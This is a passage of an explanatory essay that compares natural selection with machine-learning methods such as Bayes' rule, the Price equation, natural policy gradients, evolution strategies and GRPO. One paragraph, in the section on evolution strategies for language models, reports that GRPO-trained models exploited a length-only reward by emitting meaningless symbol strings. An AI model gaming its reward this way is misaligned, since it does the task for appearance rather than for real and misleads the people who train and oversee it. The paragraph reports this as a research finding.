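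Realists sometimes use evolution to discredit some moral beliefs while keeping others. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that selection explains why people favour their relatives and friends, and that impartial concern for everyone survives this challenge because it comes from reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that a similar explanation is easy to construct for impartial concern. In small groups that rarely met outsiders, selection could have favoured sympathy for anyone in pain, because little of it would have been wasted on people outside the group. A merely possible explanation of this kind therefore discredits neither belief. To discredit a belief, the explanation would have to be true and rule out that people found good reasons for holding the belief.

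People who want to change how they or others behave most need to know what triggers a motive. In *Break the shackles of genes and memes and escape to utopia*, the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby is more hopeful about adapting social structures to human needs than about rebelling against human nature. Work by Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell suggests how this might be done. They argue that people evolved to be hostile to outsiders when they see signs of threat, such as disease or competition, and more welcoming when they see few such signs. If that is right, people who want less hostility could reduce the threats and correct false reports of them.

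## Is natural selection mathematically a form of learning?

Natural selection and AI training both proceed by repeated small steps, but several mathematical results connect them more closely. Most of these results show that the rule by which selection changes a population can be rewritten as a rule that statisticians or engineers use for learning. The earlier example is enough to check them. Type A has a fitness of 1.0, type B has a fitness of 1.1, and mean fitness is 1.01, so B's share rises from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. The replicator equation gives this new share by multiplying each type's current share by its fitness and dividing by mean fitness.

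### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. It then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a bag holds 90 fair coins and 10 bent ones that land heads 55% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets heads. The prior probability that the coin is bent is 0.10, and heads is 1.1 times as likely with a bent coin as with a fair one. The new probability is 0.055/0.505, or 10.9%, which is also B's share after one generation. The two still match after 23 heads in a row and 23 generations, when both are about one half.

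McGee's (2021) *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information* uses this match to describe a population as a learner. In this description, the shares of the types are the population's current hypothesis about which type suits the environment, and their reproductive success is the evidence. But only the arithmetic matches. A probability of 10.9% describes somebody's uncertainty about whether one coin is bent or fair, whereas the population contains both A's and B's, and their shares can change without anybody being uncertain.

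### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published a more general equation in 1970. It applies to any measurable trait and allows for offspring that differ from their parents.

Write q for a type's share of the population, w for its fitness and z for its value of the trait. Let w̄ and z̄ be the population's averages of fitness and of the trait. The derivation then takes three steps:

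1. By the replicator equation, the type's offspring make up a share qw/w̄ of the next generation.
2. If those offspring differ from their parents by Δz on average, the next generation's average trait is the sum of (qw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all types.
3. Subtracting the old average leaves the change, which splits into two parts:

Change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here E means the average over the parents. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which equals E(wz) − w̄z̄. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The first term of the equation is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to transmission.

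To check the equation on the example, let the trait be 1 for B's and 0 for A's, so its average is B's share. Then E(wz) is 0.10 × 1.1 = 0.11, and w̄z̄ is 1.01 × 0.10 = 0.101. The covariance is 0.009, and dividing by 1.01 gives a rise of 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points. The second part is zero because offspring are exact copies of their parents.

If mutation turns 9 of the B's 110 offspring into A's, the second part becomes −0.009/1.01, which cancels the first exactly, and B's share stays at 10%. Godfrey-Smith's population, in which tall individuals had shorter offspring, stayed the same for this reason. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) gives a more extreme case. If every offspring has a 1% chance of being the first type and a 99% chance of being the second, regardless of its parent's type, the first type stays at 1% however fit it is.

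### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection in 1930. A simple version follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which measures how much fitness differs between individuals. So if offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, mean fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness.

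In the example, the variance in fitness is 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.1², or 0.0009, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.01 gives a rise of 0.00089. Calculating the new mean directly, with B at 10.89% of the population, gives the same rise, from 1.01 to 1.01089.

Fisher's theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, so it does not prove that evolution always makes populations fitter, even though a variance is never negative. Stillwell (2026) describes the theorem as an identity, a statement that is true by definition, about this partial change. It gives the change in mean fitness that would result if gene frequencies changed but each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same. In sexual species, it counts only the additive variance, the part that comes from adding up the average effects of single genes. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, notes that Fisher's book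 opens with the words "Natural Selection is not Evolution". Fisher later complained that a colleague kept misreading the theorem as a claim about how mean fitness evolves.

Only one of the two claims holds for the gene that helped its carriers but crowded everyone. Carriers had 0.88 expected offspring and the rest had 0.80, so the rise in the carriers' share from 50% to 52.4% would by itself raise mean fitness by 0.002. But if crowding grows in proportion to that share, the extra carriers also lower everyone's fitness, which reduces the mean by 0.010. Mean fitness therefore falls from 0.840 to about 0.832, even though the theorem correctly gives the part of the change due to selection.

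### Selection as a gradient step

Gradient descent moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, so it is natural to compare selection with the change in shares that would increase mean fitness fastest.

That change depends on how one measures distance. If a percentage point always counts as the same distance, the steepest step raises B's share by the same amount whether it starts at 10%, 50% or 90%, because B's advantage over A is always 0.1. But under selection, B's share rises fastest when the two types are about equally common.

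The Fisher information metric removes the mismatch. Under this metric, two sets of shares are far apart if they are easy to distinguish by sampling. In a sample of 1,000, a type with a share of 1% will appear about 10 times, give or take 3, so 20 appearances would be good evidence that the share was higher. A type with a share of 50% will appear about 500 times, give or take 16, so 510 appearances would be only weak evidence of a higher share. The distance from 1% to 2% is therefore greater than the distance from 50% to 51%.

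When there are two types and B's share is q, the squared length of a small change is (change in q)² divided by q(1 − q). Under this measure, the steepest step is proportional to q(1 − q) times B's advantage. If B's share is 10% and its advantage is 0.1, that product is 0.09 × 0.1 = 0.009, and dividing by the mean fitness of 1.01 gives a rise of 0.9 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.025/1.05, or 2.4 points, at 50%, and 0.009/1.09, or 0.8 points, at 90%. All three rises match Arthur's formula.

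Stillwell credits Akin and Shahshahani with the general result. Frank (2009), in *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information*, argues that this metric is intrinsic to selection rather than one convenient choice among many. But selection reliably increases mean fitness only if each type's fitness stays fixed. The crowding gene, for example, spread while mean fitness fell.

### Two kinds of policy gradient

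A natural gradient is a gradient step that uses the Fisher information metric. A natural policy gradient applies it to reinforcement learning, and in one simple case the result is exactly the replicator equation.

Suppose a model answers a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the rewards are 1.0 for A and 1.1 for B. Each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and the softmax formula turns these logits into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that a natural gradient step raises each logit in proportion to the answer's reward. When the steps are very small, each answer's probability changes at a rate equal to that probability times the answer's reward minus the average reward. For B, this rate is 0.10 × (1.10 − 1.01), or 0.009.

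Ordinary policy gradient does not match. As Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out, it also multiplies the change in each logit by the answer's current probability. Rare answers therefore gain much more slowly. With the same learning rate, B's probability would grow at these rates:

| B's probability | Natural gradient | Ordinary gradient | Natural divided by ordinary |
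|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 0.0016 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.00099 | 0.00002 | 50 |

No single increase in the learning rate can make the two equal, because the ratio between them changes as B becomes more common.

Hennes and colleagues show how much this can matter in a coin-matching game. The learner wins a round by choosing the same side as its opponent, who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. The learner also has a third option that always loses. Ordinary policy gradient made tails so unlikely in the first phase that it recovered slowly in the second. Its regret, which is how much more the best single choice would have earned over the whole game, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. Regret stayed constant for an algorithm called Hedge, which multiplies probabilities much as selection multiplies shares.

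In the simple case of fixed rewards, both kinds of gradient come to favour the best answers, but they can divide the probability differently when several answers are equally good. If two such answers start at 20% and 10%, the replicator equation keeps their ratio at two to one, while ordinary policy gradient widens it because the more common answer's logit rises faster.

The exact match with selection also requires each answer to have its own logit in a table, so that training can change one without directly affecting the others. A real network instead computes all its logits from the same weights.

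### Multiplicative weights

Hedge belongs to a family of algorithms called multiplicative weights, which work like a person who takes advice from several forecasters and gives each a weight. After each round, the person multiplies each weight by 1 plus a learning rate times that forecaster's payoff, then rescales the weights to add up to one. For example, if there are two forecasters, the learning rate is 0.1, and the payoffs are 0 for forecaster A and 1 for forecaster B, the multipliers are 1.0 and 1.1. If B's weight starts at 10%, it rises to 10.9%. *Making the most of potential* reaches the replicator equation another way, by letting the learning rate grow without limit, so that the update becomes the same as multiplying each weight by its payoff and rescaling.

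In 2014, Chastain and colleagues extended the comparison to sexual reproduction, which puts each version of a gene into new combinations every generation. They treated each gene as a player in a game, with the gene's versions as the player's options. A version's payoff is its average fitness across the genomes that contain it. They proved that the shares of the versions follow multiplicative weights if fitness differences are small and the genes are shuffled thoroughly enough to be statistically independent. They connected this to the role of sex in evolution, because multiplicative weights balances favouring what has worked with keeping some variety.

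Meir and Parkes (2015) re-examined this theory in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*. They found that the quantity evolution supposedly maximizes follows from the process settling down, whatever the outcome, so they warn against treating it as a special advantage. *Game changing mutation* adds that Chastain and colleagues did not prove that the process settles down or that fitness always rises. The result from Chastain and colleagues describes how sexual populations change under certain conditions, but it does not explain why sex evolved.

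### What a population pays for information

Selection makes the shares of each variant in a population reflect the conditions the population has lived in. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the information gained by how far these shares have moved from where they started. If variant B goes from 10% to 100% of the population, the gain is the base-2 logarithm of 10, or about 3.3 bits.

In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura found that populations lose growth as they gain this information. After many generations, nearly everyone in the example population descends from its 100 original B's, so it is only a tenth as large as a population that started as 1,000 B's. A factor of ten is about 3.3 halvings, one for each bit. A larger advantage for B would make the change faster, but the total loss would be the same. The loss is relative to a population that was perfectly adapted from the start,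 so it doesn't mean that selection harms a population.

In *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) report that experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* do not fit Kimura's model. McGee's 2021 dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the work, describes the experiments. Four strains carried different versions of one gene and grew at different speeds. The researchers ran nine 36-hour competitions and used fluorescent markers to count each strain every four hours. Kimura's model assumes that growth rates are constant, but they fluctuated even in carefully controlled cultures. As a result, the measured loss was sometimes smaller than the information gained, which the model rules out.

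The researchers then measured the loss by comparing the fastest strain's actual growth with the whole population's growth in each interval. With this correction, the loss stayed above the information gained, and the two converged as the fastest strain took over. Arithmetic guarantees something close to this result when cells of fixed types divide at different rates, so the experiment mainly shows that real cultures can meet the theory's assumptions.

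The theory also covers conditions in which no type is always best. It then uses regret to measure loss, as in the coin-matching game. Regret compares the population's growth with that of the best fixed mixture of the same types, chosen in hindsight and facing the same sequence of conditions. McGee and colleagues prove that the information gained never exceeds the regret, however the environment changes.

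### The sense in which selection is optimal

McGee and colleagues call selection "asymptotically optimal" for the basic problem that populations face. In the example, B is always the best type, so total regret never exceeds 3.3 doublings of lost growth. That is at most 0.033 doublings per generation over 100 generations, and 0.00033 over 10,000. In the long run, the population's average growth per generation approaches that of a population made up only of B's from the start.

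This is a modest kind of optimality, and selection is not the fastest way to achieve it. An algorithm that put everything on the type with the best record so far would switch entirely to B after one generation. Selection has an advantage when conditions keep changing, because some of the less successful types remain in the population and can spread if conditions come to favour them. The dissertation proves that selection has a better worst case than more aggressive algorithms. But regret can keep growing if the best type keeps changing, and in a small population, drift can also eliminate rare types that might later have spread.

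Low regret doesn't mean the population thrives, either. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an individual does better by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Selection turns a population of cooperators into one of defectors, and mean fitness falls throughout the process. The population still has low regret, because at every stage a lineage of defectors would have grown faster than a lineage of cooperators in the same surroundings.

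Other work suggests that the amount of selection needed to gain information depends on how that amount is measured. *E. coli* cultures contain so many cells that chance hardly matters, but *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* studies finite populations, where it does. The paper measures how much selection changes who gets to reproduce. Per unit of that change, weak selection gains more information than strong selection. Earlier theories left out chance, and by this measure the limits they set were much too strict.

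### Variants that do not exist yet

The replicator equation multiplies shares that already exist. Suppose a type C would have a fitness of 1.5, but no individual has the genes for it. C's share is 0, and 0 × 1.5 is still 0. Bayes' rule has the same limit, since no amount of evidence can raise a prior probability of zero. Reinforcement learning has a milder version. If a model assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a brilliant answer, it will almost never produce that answer and so almost never get a reward for it.

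Biologists have long known that this leaves out half of evolution, the origin of new variants. *Substitution load revisited* notes that J. B. S. Haldane's calculations of the cost of selection, which came before Kimura's, assumed that a change in the environment made existing variants useful. Population genetics had not yet begun to analyse how new variants originate. McGee's dissertation also covers only existing variation, and points out that finding the best type in a complex landscape of possibilities is computationally hard.

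The computer scientist Leslie Valiant tackled that problem with a theory of evolvability, which, as McGee and colleagues summarize it, concerns whether repeated small variations and selection can find good solutions in a feasible time. Valiant treats an organism as a rule that turns conditions into responses, such as which proteins to make when certain chemicals are present. For each set of conditions there is an ideal response, and an organism's performance is how often it gives that response. Mutation supplies a limited number of variants each generation, and selection can act only on their overall performance. A kind of rule is evolvable if this process gets close to the ideal without needing an astronomical number of individuals or generations.

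Some rules are easy to learn from examples but are not evolvable. Suppose an organism can sense 100 chemicals, each present half the time at random, and the ideal is to respond when an odd number of chemicals from one particular set are present. An organism that tracks every member of the set except one will be right only half the time, no better than guessing. Selection therefore cannot favour organisms that are nearly right over those that are completely wrong. Evolution would have to find the exact set by luck from about 10^30 possible sets. Someone who saw individual examples with the correct responses could work out the set from a few hundred of them using ordinary algebra.

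So even if selection updates shares the way a good learning algorithm does, it may be unable to learn things that other algorithms learn easily. What it can learn depends on which variants arise and whether partial solutions perform better than none.

### Mutating a network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a process that does produce new variants. It starts with one neural network and repeats two steps:

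1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero.
2. Compare the loss before and after. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutated network. If it has risen, keep the mutated network with a probability that is lower the larger the rise, and otherwise return to the old one.

Whitelam and colleagues proved that when mutations are very small, this amounts to gradient descent plus random noise. A small mutation is about equally likely to raise or lower the loss. The process keeps every mutation that lowers the loss and rejects some that raise it, with more rejections where the slope is steep. On average, the weights therefore move downhill at a speed proportional to the slope. The effective learning rate is βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation and β sets how strictly the process rejects mutations that raise the loss.

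In the earlier network with a single weight, the weight starts at 1, where the slope is −4, and the best value is 3. If σ is 0.01 and β is 5, the learning rate is 0.00025, so the first step raises the weight by 0.001 on average. A typical mutation is ten times as large, so a single step looks random. But after 1,000 steps, the weight has risen by about 0.8 on average, and most runs are within about 0.25 of that.

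A stricter version, which keeps a mutation only if the loss does not rise, also moves downhill on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. The proof applies to networks of any design, and simulations with shallow and deep networks showed that the match can hold for mutations of realistic size.

This result is closer to real training than the replicator equation is, because it is about a network's weights rather than a table of separate options. It shows that blind mutation and selection can follow the same path as a method that calculates slopes, though they may need many more trials. But the process has no population, since each mutated network is compared only with the one it came from. More elaborate methods, such as those in which many networks exchange information, do not reduce to simple gradient descent. The process also relies on an explicit score, which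 nature lacks.

### Generalisation

Generalisation is how a trained network behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. Suppose a table lists the probability of each answer to each question. Rewarding the right answer to 2 + 3 changes the entries for that question but not those for 4 + 7. A network uses the same weights for both questions, so training it on one can improve or worsen its answer to the other. The effect depends on the network's design, its current weights and the rest of its training data, none of which appear in the replicator equation.

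Whitelam's result applies to networks, but it does not help much here because it does not predict how a network would behave on new inputs. It implies only that small mutations would, on average, lead to about the same behaviour on those inputs as gradient descent.

### A common law or bookkeeping?

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank makes the broadest case for treating selection and machine learning as one subject. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula from the Price equation that covers both:

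Change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is the slope of performance, the direction in which a small change helps most. The metric stretches or shrinks the step in different directions. The bias covers changes that don't come from the current slope, such as mutation that tends to go one way or momentum from earlier training steps. The noise is random change. Frank argues that the main algorithms differ in how they fill in these terms.

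| Process | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How much traits vary, and vary together, in the population | Changes in transmission |
| Gradient descent | The same in every direction | None |
| Newton's method | Shorter steps where the slope changes quickly | None |
| Adam, a common way of training networks | An estimate built up from earlier slopes | Momentum |

In the example of A and B, the metric is the variance of the trait, 0.09, and the force is B's advantage of 0.1. Their product is 0.009, the covariance in the Price equation.

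Frank's 2026 paper traces the common structure to a basic rule of calculus, the chain rule. One form of the rule splits the change in a product into two parts, each holding one factor constant. In the crowding example, this split separated the effect of having more carriers (+0.002) from the effect of lower fitness (−0.010). Engineers also use the chain rule in backpropagation, which works backwards through a network's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to an error. Frank argues that selection implicitly does something similar. Genes that, on average, contribute to reproductive success become more common, which in effect credits them for that success.

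Critics reply that the Price equation is only bookkeeping. It follows from the definition of an average, so it holds whatever happens in the population and cannot predict anything by itself. Frank largely agrees, writing that his law is "not an empirical hypothesis" and that splitting a change into two parts has no causal meaning without assumptions about causes.

His own examples also show that fitting this algebra is not enough to make natural selection a form of learning. Economists use the same split to divide the income gap between two groups into a part due to different levels of education and a part due to different pay for the same education. Demographers use it to compare death rates, and a difference in death rates between two countries is not a kind of learning.

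The narrower results are better evidence. Bayes' rule, multiplicative weights and natural policy gradient for a table of answers are all learning methods, and each changes its probabilities in the same way that selection changes the shares of types with fixed fitnesses. In that limited sense, natural selection is mathematically a form of learning. But the match does not cover where new variants come from or how a network generalises, and predictions about what goals a trained model will have depend heavily on both.

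Frank's framework still helps locate differences between natural selection and machine learning. If every wolf in a population had legs of the same length, the metric for leg length would be zero, and selection could not lengthen their legs, however much longer legs would help. Gradient descent does not need this variation because it can calculate a slope for every weight of a single network.

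## Where do natural selection and gradient descent differ?

Natural selection needs existing variation to work on, while gradient descent does not. This and other differences affect what each can produce. They also matter to a dispute over whether AI training resembles evolution at all, or is more like the learning a brain does during its lifetime.

### Undirected mutation and computed slopes

Mutations are undirected, which means that a mutation's usefulness does not make it more likely to occur. Wolves that need longer legs do not get more mutations for longer legs. The steps of gradient descent are directed, which is why *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) compares gradient methods to Lamarck's theory of evolution rather than Darwin's.

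The main effect is on speed. Finding the slopes by trial would mean changing one weight at a time and measuring the result, so a network with a billion weights would need about a billion trials for a single step. Backpropagation calculates all the slopes with roughly as much computation as running the network a few times. Mutation can change many weights at once, but a single score is not enough to identify which changes helped.

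Slopes are not always available, however. Engineers can then use evolution strategies (ES), a family of methods that need only a score. A simple version repeats three steps:

1. Make several copies of the network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score each copy on the task, and express each score as a distance above or below the average.
3. Shift the original weights towards the noise in the copies that did well and away from the noise in those that did badly.

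*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to train models to report accurately whether they know the answer to a question. The score compares a model's answer with its separate report of whether it knows the answer, and standard backpropagation does not calculate a slope across the two. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduces a version of ES that needs less computation, for models with billions of weights, and suggests using it to train networks connected to ordinary software that has no slopes, such as a calculator.

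### A population and a single network

A population can contain rare types that may become useful when conditions change. Ordinary training changes a single set of weights, so it has no comparable pool of variants, although the network can still give varied answers.

A gene's success also depends on how well its rivals in the population do, which is how the crowding gene could spread while everyone became worse off. A network's loss usually doesn't depend on how other networks perform, so a small enough step down the slope reduces it. This isn't guaranteed if networks train by competing with one another, as some game-playing systems do.

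### Recombination

Suppose one wolf has a mutation for better eyesight and another has one for longer legs. If wolves reproduced asexually, a wolf could have both only if one of the mutations occurred again in a descendant of the other wolf. With sexual reproduction, a pup can inherit both. But sex also breaks up combinations of genes that worked well, so it favours versions of genes that help alongside many different genes.

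Ordinary gradient descent doesn't combine parts of two networks the way sexual reproduction combines two parents' genes. This is less necessary because each step already combines adjustments based on many training examples. Engineers can add recombination, and some evolutionary algorithms mix parts of two parent networks.

### What a genome and a model's weights store

Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up roughly 1,300 times as much space as the human genome's 775 million bytes. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens of text, or around 60 trillion bytes.

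The two also store different things. A genome helps build a brain, but what the brain then learns does not go back into the genome. If a person learns French, their children still have to learn it themselves. Gradient descent stores what a model learns, including French, directly in its weights. The genome may be more like the code that sets up and trains a network, which can be very short. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT does this for a small language model in about 600 lines.

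Natural selection and gradient descent differ in how much they can learn from experience. Selection acts on the results of a whole lifetime, mainly through how many offspring an organism leaves. Pretraining measures an error on every token and uses it to adjust the weights that produce later predictions.

To simulate evolution followed by learning within a lifetime, researchers can evolve a network's starting weights and then train it with gradient descent. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025), networks with evolved starting weights reached the target performance in fewer rounds of training than networks without them. The evolved networks' internal representations also developed differently. So evolution can shape how a learner learns as well as what it can do at birth.

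### Changing environments and chosen objectives

Nobody chose which traits natural selection would favour. That depends on climate, food, predators and rivals, all of which can change, sometimes because of the organisms themselves. Beavers, for example, build dams and then live in the ponds that form. Hamidi and Deacon argue that "search" is a poor word for this process because it suggests a known goal and an end point.

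Developers choose the loss or reward used to train a model, and they can change it after inspecting the results. Natural selection has no equivalent to this control, although breeders have some of it. The contrast is weaker in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training examples, so the material it learns from changes as its answers change. Developers may also update the reward model, but people still decide what earns a reward.

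### Training on human text

Natural selection produced the first animals with eyes without any sighted animals to copy. Pretraining, by contrast, starts from a huge record of human writing, including arguments, plans, jokes and complaints. A model can therefore pick up human concepts and ways of talking about motives without going through the history that produced them in people.

The nearest human equivalent to training on text is learning from culture, which happens within a lifetime and on a much smaller scale. By a common estimate, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Kimi K2's training text was about 100,000 times as long.

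### Do the two kinds of search find different solutions?

ES uses undirected variation, as evolution does, but no network in it survives or reproduces. Experiments with ES can therefore show what undirected variation does, but they can't test natural selection as a whole.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues made an early comparison in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017). They trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using evolution strategies (ES), a gradient-based reinforcement learning method, and a genetic algorithm, which mutates a population and keeps the best performers. Once the networks walked about equally well, the researchers added random noise to the weights and measured how much performance fell. The ES networks lost the least performance and the genetic algorithm's networks lost the most, so robustness is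 not a general feature of evolved networks.

The likely reason is that ES maximizes the average score of all the noisy copies rather than the score of the network at their centre. One of the paper's simpler tests shows this with a doughnut-shaped landscape, where scores are high on the ring and zero in the hole. With large enough noise, ES put its centre in the hole because the copies around it landed on the ring. With very small noise, it behaved much like a method that follows the slope. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) later proved that, with enough copies, ES gives the same update as estimating the slope from random changes of the same size. This fits the doughnut result because a slope estimated from large changes can differ from the slope at a point.

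Evolution and gradient descent can also produce networks with nearly the same output but very different internals. On the website Picbreeder, users repeatedly picked images they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the small networks that drew them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) used gradient descent to train networks to reproduce some of these images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The copies were nearly perfect, but the trained networks lacked the orderly internal parts that the evolved networks reused across the image. Small changes to the trained networks' weights also tended to distort the image in incoherent ways.

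The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that gradient descent was responsible. Picbreeder's users also had no fixed target, and they developed their images from simpler ones. The follow-up *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) found that gradient descent can also produce orderly networks, but only if the number of layers and connections falls within a narrow range.

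Other comparisons are mixed. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) found that a search procedure and gradient descent produced internal representations with almost nothing in common on an image-recognition task. However, two networks trained by gradient descent from different random starts can also use their units differently, so this difference is hard to interpret. Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025), in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, simulated mixtures of molecules that learn to tell chemical "cocktails" apart. Repeatedly mutating the molecules and keeping the best mixture performed about as well as gradient descent.

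### Evolution strategies for language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) showed that blind search can work in a model with billions of weights, which many researchers had assumed was hopeless. They used only 30 noisy copies per step to train existing language models of up to 8 billion weights on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points across seven models, compared with 21 for GRPO, the RL method described earlier that compares answers within a group.

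The size of this lead depends on how well the researchers set up GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the test with one of the same models:

| Countdown accuracy, Qwen-2.5-1.5B | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Abdi and colleagues compared ES with GRPO on two models and four tasks, and GRPO did slightly better in most comparisons. ES also damaged an earlier skill. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell by about 10% from its best level under ES but stayed stable under GRPO.

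In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) explain how evolution strategies (ES) and GRPO, a gradient-based method, can score alike yet change a model differently. They used each method to train a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. ES moved the weights about 90 to 100 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost unrelated direction. Yet models whose weights lay on the straight line between the two results also performed well.

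They explain that most directions make almost no difference to the task score, so noise makes ES drift along them at random. On a completely flat landscape, the expected squared distance after T steps is α²Td/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, this gives 7,500, or a distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was also 87. After all four tasks, or 400 steps, the formula and the measurement both gave 173. Nearly all the movement was therefore drift, and the small remainder produced the learning. Hoy and colleagues note that other researchers have found similar random walks in the evolution of the influenza virus.

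The drift can have side effects. General knowledge scores fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO, although ES did better on a test of following instructions. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that large weight changes don't necessarily cause forgetting. They found that a small set of the larger changes accounted for the gains, and that other abilities mostly survived with suitable settings. They attribute the earlier losses to overfitting, because Abdi and colleagues had used only 200 training examples per task.

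Ba and colleagues also found that the two methods differ in the range of problems a trained model can solve. GRPO improved accuracy on a single try more than ES did, but ES did better on average when a model had 16 or 32 tries and needed only one correct answer. In the easier of two training settings, GRPO left models worse than before training at both 16 and 32 tries in 15 of 18 comparisons. One likely reason is that policy-gradient training, as described earlier, tends to favour answers that are already common.

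The method may also affect whether a model exploits flaws in its reward. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalized it for moving too far from the original model. ES did not do this, even without the penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES benefits less from a trick that stops working when the weights change slightly. The walking experiment makes this explanation plausible, but the result comes from one simple task.

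The experiments show that the choice of method can affect forgetting, variety and perhaps cheating, even when scores are similar. But all these language models had already been pretrained on human text by gradient descent, so the results do not tell us what kind of mind an evolutionary process would produce from scratch.

### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime of learning?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks training a model should be compared to what happens in one brain during one life, rather than to evolution, as it usually is. Byrnes, who proposed the mechanism for status described earlier, makes a similar case. On this view, evolution corresponds to the developers choosing an architecture, a learning rule and a reward.

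| Biology | If training is like evolution | If training is like a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' choice of design and reward |
| Genome | Weights | Code for the network and its training |
| Within-lifetime learning | Learning during a conversation | Training |
| What an adult has learned | What the model has picked up in the conversation | Weights |

Genomes and weights store different things, which supports comparing gradient descent to learning within a lifetime. Weights and the connections in an adult brain both hold learned content and change in response to a stream of detailed experience. But a newborn brain has innate reward circuits and reflexes, while a network usually starts with random weights. Byrnes also makes the comparison mainly for future AI that learns as brains do, and thinks pretraining is unlike anything in a brain. Pretraining turns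 text directly into a tendency to produce similar text, whereas a person can hear a sentence many times without wanting to say it.

The division may be less clear in biology, because selection also takes place within a single life. When an infection begins, the immune system makes more of the semi-random antibodies that happen to fit the germ. Hamidi and Deacon review proposals that patterns of brain activity also copy themselves, vary and compete, though they accept that this is still hypothetical.

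### Why did human capabilities rise so fast?

Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, with little change in their brains. Some AI researchers expect similarly rapid progress once training produces a system that learns faster than the training process. Pope argues that rapid human progress had a cause that AI development lacks.

Pope's explanation begins with how much faster brains update than genomes. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while selection adjusts the genome once. For most of the history of life, death erased nearly everything brains had learned. Then human culture let people pass some of their knowledge on. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would gather information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The figure holds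 only if an update to a brain carries at least as much information as a generation of selection.

So the jump came from saving what animals had always learned and then lost. AI developers already save what a model learns, because training writes it into the weights. They also use most of their computing power to train a large model rather than to run an outer search over millions of short-lived learners. Pope mentions a well-known method that used two levels of learning, with 10 to 40 times as much computing in the inner level as in the outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner learning.

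Current models learn things during a conversation and normally lose them when it ends, which resembles the human case. Notes that carry over to later conversations could work somewhat as culture did. But a model learns far more in training than it can in one conversation, so there is no equivalent of the billion-to-one ratio in Pope's account. Pope also allows for sudden progress from other causes, including AI systems that improve AI research and systems that seek out their own training data.

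### Animals and ghosts

Karpathy offered a third comparison, between evolution and pretraining, in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have built in much of the ability. Developers cannot rerun evolution and instead use pretraining as a crude substitute, which gives a model a useful starting point for later learning. Because that starting point comes from imitating text, Karpathy calls the resulting models "ghosts" rather than animals.

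This view combines parts of the other two. Pretraining, like the zebra's evolution, supplies abilities before reinforcement learning begins. But it also fills the model with memorized facts, which evolution did not do. Karpathy considers some of this knowledge a hindrance.

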